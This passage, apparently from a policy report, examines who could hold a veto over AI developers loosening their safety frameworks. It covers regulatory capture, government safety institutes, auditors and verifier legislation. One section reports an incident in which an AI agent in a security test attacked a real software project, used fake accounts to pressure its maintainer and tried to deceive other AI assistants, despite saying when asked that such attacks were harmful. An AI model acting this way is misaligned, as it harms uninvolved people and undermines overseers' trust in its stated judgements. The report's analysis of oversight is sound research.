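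Careers are another route to capture, since an overseer who hopes to work for the company may not want to annoy it. The evidence is mixed. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research inconclusive on whether moves between government and industry have weakened the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found both stricter enforcement and more complex regulation among those who made such moves. The complexity may arise because experience with complicated rules makes a former official more valuable to an employer. A job move is therefore poor evidence that someone was lenient. But federal agencies are large, and an AI evaluator whose staff have few likely future employers may be more vulnerable.

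An overseer can also come to see problems the way the industry does without being offered money or work. Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people who belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. He cites an experiment in which Swiss officers in training, assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than others. He also recounts a 2010 bank visit in which an executive mistook a banking regulator for a member of the new consumer protection agency, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

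Kwak concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, because the people concerned can always give plausible reasons for their views. Several features of AI make such capture more likely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how hard it is for regulators not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) links capture to fast innovation, concentrated resources and a regulator that knows less than the industry. An outside party that reads only the company's tests, and discusses them only with the company's staff, may gradually adopt the company's idea of acceptable risk.

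The number of refusals is weak evidence about capture, because a party that never refuses may be captured, or the company may be dropping its worst proposals before submitting them. The party's reasons, the changes it obtained before agreeing, and whether it runs its own tests and consults critics of the company would be more informative.

### When would a party agree?

Money can affect a party's decision. Suppose that the party cares only about its own losses. Let *p* be the chance that the revision leads to harm, *A* the party's loss if it agrees and harm follows, and *R* its certain loss from refusing. Agreeing costs the party *p* × *A* on average and refusing costs it *R*, so it agrees when *p* is less than *R* ÷ *A*.

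The figures below are invented. The last row shows the best decision for society as a whole, where *R* is the benefit lost by refusing and *A* is the total harm.

| Who decides | Loss from refusing (*R*) | Loss if it agreed and harm follows (*A*) | Agrees if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | $2m in fees | $5m, the cap on its liability | 40% |
| Insurer | $10m in premium | $300m, the policy limit | 3.3% |
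| Society | $1bn | $100bn | 1% |

If a revision had a 10% chance of leading to harm, society would expect to lose $10bn for a benefit of $1bn, so the party should refuse. The insurer would refuse too, since it would expect to lose $30m by agreeing and only $10m by refusing. But the auditor would agree, since it would expect to lose $500,000 by agreeing and $2m by refusing.

To match society's threshold, a party must stand to lose 100 times as much from a harmful agreement as from a refusal. For the auditor, that would mean raising its liability to $200m or cutting the fees at stake to $50,000. Protecting the fees would probably be easier, for example by paying the auditor in advance for a fixed term.

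Too much liability can make a party too cautious. A party that would lose $100,000 by refusing and $100m if it agreed and harm followed would agree only when the risk of harm was below 0.1%. It would refuse revisions with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, which society would want to allow.

The result also depends on how likely the auditor is to have to pay damages. If injured people had only a one in four chance of winning in court, its expected loss would be $1.25m even if harm were certain. That is less than its $2m in fees, so it would agree to anything. But if the auditor keeps only $400,000 of those fees after costs, its threshold falls to 8%. The cap is also a simplification, because a limit in the auditor's contract with the company would not normally bind an injured stranger who sued under section 324A, although the auditor cannot pay out more than it has.

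The model leaves out reputation and conscience, which could matter more than the money. An auditor that approved a catastrophic change might lose all its clients, and many people would refuse a revision they thought dangerous even if refusing hurt them. For an unpaid trustee or a government body that is immune from lawsuits, both losses could be close to zero in money terms, and the model then predicts nothing. It also allows only a yes or a no, whereas a real party could ask for changes.

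Another omission is that the party has to estimate *p*, largely from the company's own evidence. An insurer that consistently underestimates the risk by half will agree to revisions with a true risk of up to 6.7%. Cultural capture could cause such underestimates without changing anyone's pay. Growing dependence on the company's money affects *R* instead. If the auditor's fees from the company doubled to $4m while its liability stayed the same, its threshold would rise from 40% to 80%.

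### A small pool of experts

The people best able to judge a developer's evidence often have ties to developers. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees may also struggle to sell their shares quickly, because many of these companies are still private.

Experts also change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, names 18 contributors. Its footnotes disclose that six have changed employer since doing some or all of their work on it. One went to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, one to California's Office of Emergency Services, two to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. None of this suggests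 misconduct. But a rule that excluded everyone who had recently worked for a developer, or might soon do so, would rule out many of the people qualified to serve.

Higher liability could shrink the pool of candidates further. A small group of evaluators could not pay a $200m claim, so it would have to buy insurance, turn down the role or ask the company to cover its losses. If the company agreed to cover them, the evaluators would again have little to lose by approving a bad revision.

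Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for lead auditors than for others involved in an audit. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, while the others should disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a developer's recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. An outside party could adopt a similar division by letting recent employees and shareholders advise on a loosening but not vote on it. The voters would be more independent but know less, and they might have to rely on advisers who learned to think about risk at the company requesting the change.

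## Government safety institutes and regulators

A government can hire specialists to judge a developer's evidence without taking the developer's money, and several already employ people who test frontier models. But the main public candidates for this role in Britain, the United States and the European Union have no general power to block a change to a company's safety framework, and each would need something different to get that power.

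### What each body can do today

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100m, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It is a directorate of the science ministry and has no separate legal existence. Under its original name, the AI Safety Institute, it listed its core functions as evaluation, research and information exchange. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of informing policy. It tests developers' models by agreement.

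AISI is part of a British ministry, and ministries can sign contracts much as a private person can, so it could probably accept a veto from a developer. The ministry would have to use the veto fairly, could not promise in advance how it would decide, and might face a court challenge if it refused consent. The political obstacles look harder than the legal ones, because most frontier developers are American and the US government may not welcome a British veto over their policies.

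The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little to assess models systematically. Developers submit models voluntarily and can stop at any time. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give CAISI a basis in statute, but its mission would be to help develop "voluntary best practices".

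American agencies need authority from Congress to act, and CAISI's authority probably does not cover a veto. An executive order of June 2026 also forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products. CAISI could argue that a veto is not imposed if the company volunteers for it, but a cautious government lawyer might still advise against the arrangement.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025 and has the strongest legal powers of the five bodies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Article 93 also comes close to concurrence. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission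 may make them binding, and the provider then cannot drop them on its own. But these talks take place when the Commission is considering measures against a model, so they do not suit routine revisions of a framework.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it and state law has them supervise charities. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives that office several rights to information.

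| What OpenAI does | What the California attorney general gets |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit plans to agree to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself, or a headquarters outside California | At least 21 days' written notice with all material facts, and experts at the nonprofit's expense |
| OpenAI materially changes the authority of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
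| OpenAI materially amends the contract that gives this committee a say over safety decisions | A prompt copy |
| OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework | Nothing specific |

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) similarly describes advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, reports that Delaware also gets 21 days' notice of the main structural changes.

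OpenAI would therefore have to give advance notice of loosening its Preparedness Framework only if the change also affected the committee's authority. Even then, the memorandum gives the attorney general no express right to object. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but it would have to show that OpenAI had broken a commitment. OpenAI never committed to keeping its framework unchanged.

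The memorandum contains one real veto, since neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw its undertakings alone. If the parties added a paragraph requiring the state's agreement to loosen the framework, OpenAI could not remove that paragraph alone. The California attorney general would probably need less new law to hold a veto than any other public body.

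But the arrangement would cover only OpenAI. Anthropic has no controlling charity for the states to supervise. An attorney general's office also consists mainly of lawyers, and the memorandum lets California charge the nonprofit for experts only when they review matters that require 21 days' notice. Outsiders would struggle to judge how well the office did the job. Not For Private Gain could rate OpenAI only "presumed compliant" on its duty to meet the attorneys general regularly, because nothing about the meetings is public.

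### AISI's technical depth and its own failure

Of these bodies, AISI has the strongest public evidence of expertise, some of which comes from its investigation of its own mistake. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

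In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI says the attack did no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how AISI looked into the causes. On long tasks, a model periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They also asked it separately whether an attack would do harm.

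After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt someone.

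AISI's experiment shows that a model can recognise an action as harmful when questioned and then take it anyway. A company that wants to relax a safeguard might cite its model's answers in support, and an outside party that only read the company's interviews with the model would not find out whether the model acts on those answers.

The researchers had access to the models' full reasoning and could run them with cyber safeguards switched off, but they could not determine whether Anthropic's alignment training explained the gap between what the models said and what they did, because they lacked detailed information about the training. They also excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often for the results to be reliable. A body with a veto would need the power to demand detailed information about training, and might still face questions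 that nobody can answer yet.

The incident also counts against AISI. Its staff gave capable hacking agents internet access and learned what the agents had done only after spotting the data transfers. To its credit, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, published a report a week later, and worked on test security. It also shared transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for separate review. But AISI decided the scope of its own investigation, which concentrated on the model's alignment and left test security to other work. If AISI held a veto, someone else should investigate its mistakes, especially since an outside party can itself cause harm by rerunning dangerous tests.

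### Governments that want fewer restrictions

A publicly funded body doesn't depend on developers' fees, but the government that funds it has its own interests. Governments buy AI, promote their AI industries and hope to gain an advantage over other countries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose framework it might have to judge. Its vice-chair also advises the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

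California has an economic interest in OpenAI. The state's memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says the state's attorney general was ready to sue over the restructuring but held back after reaching agreements with the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly told the attorney general he wanted to stay in California. The state won real concessions, but a company that can move its headquarters has some influence over an elected official even if it pays that official nothing.

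The June 2026 executive order shows how industry pressure can affect oversight in Washington. Two weeks before signing it, President Trump had dropped an earlier version after companies complained of overregulation. He cancelled the first signing because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China and everyone else, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026). A draft had asked developers for 90 days' access to advanced models before public release, and the signed order asks for 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Participation is voluntary.

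Under the order, the government uses a classified process to decide which models it will ask to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision.

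The administration shared its testing framework with the largest AI companies but did not publish it. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, signed a letter asking for its release (ARI, 2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay secret but warned that a framework known only to the largest developers could lead to regulatory capture. The framework was still secret on 6 October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). If an agency used a secret standard to approve the loosening of an AI safety framework, outsiders could not tell whether its decisions were sound or too lenient.

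The US government can already block access to a model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. The directive came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests. Sexton writes that it did not follow from any systematic evaluation. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A developer would find it hard to plan around a veto used like this, and might suspect that a refusal was more about politics than safety.

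In Anthropic's case there were grounds for suspicion, because the company had already fallen out with the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department blacklisted the company. A veto over Anthropic's safety framework would not have applied, because the dispute concerned its usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with Claude. But the government was asking for fewer restrictions. If the government asked a developer to exempt military models from a safeguard in its framework, that would loosen the framework, and a federal agency with the veto would have to decide on its own government's request.

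The government could also acquire a financial interest in AI companies. Not For Private Gain mentions an OpenAI proposal that these companies give the Trump administration a 5% stake. A federal agency would then be ruling on safeguards that might reduce the value of the government's shares.

### Why agencies rarely pay for their mistakes

A US agency that agreed to a disastrous loosening would probably owe the victims nothing. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but with an exception for "discretionary" functions. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this exception to safety certification. A fire on a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board, and the claimants argued that US officials had been negligent in certifying the aircraft. The Court rejected the claims, holding that judges should not second-guess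 the regulator's decision to spot-check manufacturers' work when it lacked the resources to inspect everything.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the exception. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Court let the case go ahead because the exception protects judgements based on policy, and an official who ignores a specific mandatory instruction is not exercising judgement.

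The wording of the mandate could therefore decide whether an agency can be held liable at all. If the law required CAISI to agree whenever it thought a loosening was reasonable, a bad decision would almost certainly fall within the exception. If the law barred CAISI from agreeing before it received certain test results, victims might be able to sue when it agreed without those results, though they would still need a claim that state law would recognise against a private person. The EU has a broadly similar rule. Where one of its institutions has wide discretion, claimants generally have to show that it manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion.

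Without liability, an agency's caution depends on whom it expects to blame it. People usually notice a harm that follows an approval more than a benefit lost through a refusal, which could make officials too strict. But the president can dismiss or overrule officials who slow down an industry he wants to promote, and that could make them too lenient. In the earlier model, the agency's losses from agreeing and refusing are political and can change after an election. One advantage of immunity is that the agency doesn't have to fear a developer bankrupting it with a lawsuit over a refusal.

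### How the FAA lost sight of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a clear statutory mandate, legal power to refuse approval and decades of experience, but it still approved an airliner without properly understanding a system that contributed to two fatal crashes.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. It once appointed these employees individually and supervised them directly. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them, and the FAA oversaw the unit they worked in. The arrangement saved public money and used engineers who knew the aircraft best, but the people acting for the regulator depended on Boeing for pay and promotion.

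Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, under pressure from a competing Airbus model. It wanted the aircraft to fly so much like earlier 737s that airlines would not have to retrain pilots in simulators. The new engines made the aircraft handle differently in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could automatically push the nose down based on the reading of a single sensor.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as certification went on, from 28 of 87 plans initially to 79 of 91 by November 2016. Meanwhile Boeing made MCAS more powerful, letting it move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group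 responsible for training requirements. Neither that group's report nor the pilots' manuals mentioned MCAS.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the resulting crash killed 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

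The House transportation committee's September 2020 report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees authorised to act for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

Boeing's deception explains part of this failure, since an honest company might have told the FAA about the stronger MCAS. But the FAA had also made itself easier to deceive. Each task it delegated left its staff with less first-hand knowledge, which made it more natural to delegate the next one. CAISI could end up in the same position, even if nobody there is bribed or hoping for an industry job, because $15 million does not pay for enough of its own tests.

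The important change to MCAS also came after the first safety assessment. An AI company could likewise alter its tests after winning agreement for a new method, so the outside party would have to keep checking. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and by restricting what the FAA can delegate on new safety-critical features. An outside party should never delegate checks on a developer's newest and most dangerous capabilities to the developer's own staff.

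### Making a public body harder to pressure

A statute would settle whether an agency may hold a veto, and could guarantee the agency access and funding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to private verifiers. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. According to Hashim and colleagues, the blocking powers apply to models, so Congress might have to add a clause covering changes to safety frameworks.

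Government could also set a minimum. An August 2026 blueprint by ARI (2026) would have the federal government set binding standards for each developer's framework, and in September ARI (2026) and its allies asked senators for government-set safety standards. A company could not lawfully loosen its framework below such a minimum, even if an outside party agreed. The outside party's agreement would then matter only for promises that go beyond the minimum. But the regulator could weaken the minimum too, and the current administration has shown little interest in strict rules.

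Fixed terms are meant to protect decision-makers from dismissal after an unwelcome refusal, but in the United States they may offer little protection. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, years before Hanson's term was due to end. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep members of two other independent boards out of office while they challenged their removal. An agency whose members the president can dismiss would be a risky sole holder of the veto. A contract could reduce the risk a little by passing the veto to another named body if the government removes the decision-makers early.

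Publishing reasons is easier and would work under any government. The agency could publish each decision, the evidence behind it, any changes it had obtained, and any contact with ministers or White House staff about the case. It could keep dangerous technical details confidential. This would not stop a president from forcing an approval, but it would make a forced approval easier to spot, which is impossible when the standard is classified.

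Stationing examiners inside the companies would be the most direct way to avoid the FAA's loss of first-hand knowledge. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would embed federal examiners at the developers of the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards while the company was building them. The proposal cites the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants as precedents. Resident examiners could notice a company reinterpreting a rule or changing a test without amending its framework, which an office that only receives documents would probably miss.

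Ten examiners at each of five developers would cost $20 million a year, assuming $400,000 per examiner including overheads. That is a third more than CAISI's entire current budget. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

Examiners who spend every day with a company's staff may also start to think like them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The NRC limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. AI examiners should probably move sooner, perhaps every two years, although the agency would lose some of their knowledge of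 the company's systems with each move. They should only report what they find, and colleagues based elsewhere should decide whether to agree to a loosening.

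## Accredited auditors and independent evaluators

A developer could give a private firm a veto by contract, without waiting for a legislature, and no president could dismiss the people who exercise it. Several firms already test frontier models or inspect technology companies' controls. But a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and auditors normally check whether a company follows its rules rather than decide whether it may relax them.

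### Three kinds of firm

Technical evaluators test models and look for ways around their safeguards. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. By the standard Adan and colleagues applied to African evaluators, METR is only partly in control of its work, because a developer could stop providing the credits.

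Assurance firms come from accounting and security certification. They read documents, interview staff, sample records and then sign a formal opinion, following professional rules on evidence and conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms understand governance and internal controls. In her view, neither background qualifies a firm to judge every part of an AI system. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she stands to gain from demand for them. Still, the division she describes matters for choosing who must agree to a change, because some changes, such as raising the threshold for biological weapons, are mainly scientific questions, and others, such as letting fewer people approve a decision, are questions of governance.

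Licensed verifiers are still mostly a proposal. Under several bills, a public body would license or designate them as independent verification organisations. Technical evaluators and assurance firms could both apply, so a licence would give the holder legal standing but not necessarily new skills.

### Who checks the checker

In accreditation, a separate body formally examines whether an auditor is competent and impartial and uses sound methods, and it can withdraw its approval later. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this for laboratories and certification firms. National bodies like UKAS also assess one another, so that companies in one country can rely on certificates from another.

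UKAS and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and certification firms, have formed a consortium that aims to make AI evaluation more effective, according to IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, which has joined it. Accredited firms can already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard concerns how a company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects mistakes, so a company could meet it even with a lax danger threshold.

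No accreditation scheme for auditors of frontier safety frameworks appears to be operating yet. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes four business groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The groups had reason to stress the problem because they were opposing an auditing bill, but the committee reached a similar view. It blamed the repeated failure of audit requirements in California on the lack of rules about who may audit and by what standard.

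The state has since started to write those rules. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 covers how verification organisations assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would require the state to set up a new commission by 1 July 2027 to write the criteria for verifiers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

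Other states are at an earlier stage. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* would have a state office accredit firms to verify that developers comply with their own frameworks. The office could revoke a firm's accreditation and bar the firm's employees from joining a developer for a time after they leave. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of verification organisations, including whether a licensing scheme would be feasible.

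Anyone choosing an outside party before such a scheme is running will therefore have to check an auditor's competence without a licence to rely on. The trial on an old revision described earlier would be one way.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

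The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points to a vague reference to future laws and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

It originally had no deadlines either, but in early December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines, none of which applies to the auditors' own work. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by the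 same date.

On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it finishes the standards the auditor will use. That could be useful if the auditor comments on the drafts, but the company would still write the final version.

Desai's main criticism is that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a specialist with full access to its models, another could hire a consultancy to review a few documents, and both would have kept their promise. An auditor might also review controls it helped design.

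The bigger limitation of relying on auditors for concurrence is the scope of their audits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that has decided to accept more risk, as long as its systems behave as planned.

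European rules have a similar gap. Fortune (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of how companies evaluate their models. Its Code of Practice does call for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access for testing. This access helps evaluators find dangerous capabilities, but it gives them no say over how the developer changes its framework.

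### What the proposed verifiers could refuse

The most detailed American plan is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026 by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier at least twice a year. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate.

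The draft defines adequacy as a developer reducing catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An outside party would have to make nearly the same judgment before agreeing to a loosening, which is far more than an ordinary compliance audit covers.

The verifier could recommend changes to the framework. The developer would then have to tell CAISI what it intended to do and attach the verifier's signed opinion on whether that was enough. If a breach of the verification rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer it to the US attorney general within seven days. Breaches of some duties, such as denying the verifier access, could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

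None of this would let the verifier veto a loosening. A developer that significantly changed its framework would only have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, as in California. The verifier might later call the new version inadequate, but by then it would already be in force. The public might not hear of the criticism, because the draft exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests.

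The draft also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they have audited, including suits for negligence. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The draft leaves ordinary common-law claims against developers in place.

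A careless verifier could still lose its business, because CAISI would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve an acceptable level of risk mitigation. Losing the licence may matter more to a small firm than a lawsuit its insurer would pay for. But the scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, so verifiers would have less reason to protect their licences as that date approached.

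An earlier proposal gave legal protection to the developer instead. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Fathom asked state lawmakers that year to set up voluntary testing panels and give companies that proved they met safety standards some immunity from claims over harm. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813. By June 2026 the committee's summary of that bill listed no immunity for developers, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

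| Scheme | How a developer gets its checker | What the checker can do about a loosening | Who gains protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Hires its own | Report on whether controls work | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Hires a licensed firm | Call the new framework inadequate and recommend changes | The verifier |
| California's SB 813 | Hires one if it wishes | Assess the system against a standard | Nobody, in the June 2026 version |
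| Fathom's 2025 model | Opts in to a testing panel | Withhold certification | The certified developer |

Fathom's model comes closest to giving a verifier real power over a loosening. If a company needed certification to keep its immunity, a verifier could threaten to withdraw the certification when the company weakened its safeguards. The company could still go ahead, but it would have no immunity if sued. But people injured after a mistaken certification would find it harder to recover damages from the company, and they might have nobody to sue if the law also protected the verifier.

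Illinois lawmakers passed a narrower bill, SB 315, in May 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The bill does not require auditors to assess whether a framework is strict enough, so they could find a developer fully compliant even if it had just removed half its commitments.

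### Anthropic and evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has asked for stronger outside checks than most of these schemes would provide. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that independent parties test the most powerful models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. The California committee quotes him as wanting the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed". Under the company's accompanying plan, evaluators would review each developer's risk report and publish any disagreement with its main claims.

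Evaluators could learn more if they worked inside the company. An embedded evaluator could see early test results, talk to the engineers who ran the tests, and notice when staff began to read a rule more leniently. A reviewer who gets only a finished report may never learn about a test with unfavorable results. But embedded evaluators depend on the company for access and see its employees every day, so they face the same risk of capture as resident bank examiners.

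*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the search for independent evaluators and the limits of what outside criticism can achieve. METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but still agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer can publish both views and leave readers to weigh them. With a veto, METR would also have had to decide whether a conclusion it accepted, reached by a method it questioned, justified relaxing a safeguard.

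Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. That depends largely on whether reviewers get any authority along with access. Anthropic's trust must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, which gives the reviewers some protection from management, but neither the trust nor the reviewers can block a change to the safety framework.

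Amodei seems unlikely to give outside evaluators the power to block policy changes soon. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause and for adopting a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that the company needed to change its policy, but an evaluator who can only observe such changes does little to reassure people who fear more of them.

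### Checking a rule and agreeing to lower it

An auditor normally checks a company's practice against an existing standard. For example, if a framework requires the company to test each new model before release, the auditor can check the dates to see whether it did. But if the company wants to test half as often, the auditor has no agreed standard for judging whether that is acceptable.

Auditors have good reason to prefer being asked whether a test took place rather than whether society can do without it, because a factual finding is much easier to defend than a judgement. One commenter told NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied AI accountability, that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance.

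Financial auditors often judge whether a company's controls are effective as well as whether staff follow them, so the difference is not absolute. The Great American draft would similarly have one firm assess both compliance and adequacy. An auditor that has spent a year examining a developer's tests may also know more about a proposed loosening than any newcomer could learn in a few weeks, and it would be wasteful to ignore that knowledge.

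An auditor that agrees to loosen a company's framework and later audits the company has to review its own decision. If it lets a developer relax a security rule in March and finds in September that the change has made the model much easier to steal, reporting the problem would mean admitting its own mistake. Under US securities rules, accountants are not independent if they audit their own work or act as the client's management, and an auditor with a veto could end up doing both.

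A veto could also make the audit harder. Engineers may speak less openly about a failure to an auditor who will soon decide whether their team can drop a burdensome safeguard than to one who only wants to understand what happened. The company can't simply order its staff to be candid, and the auditor would find it hard to tell what they had left out.

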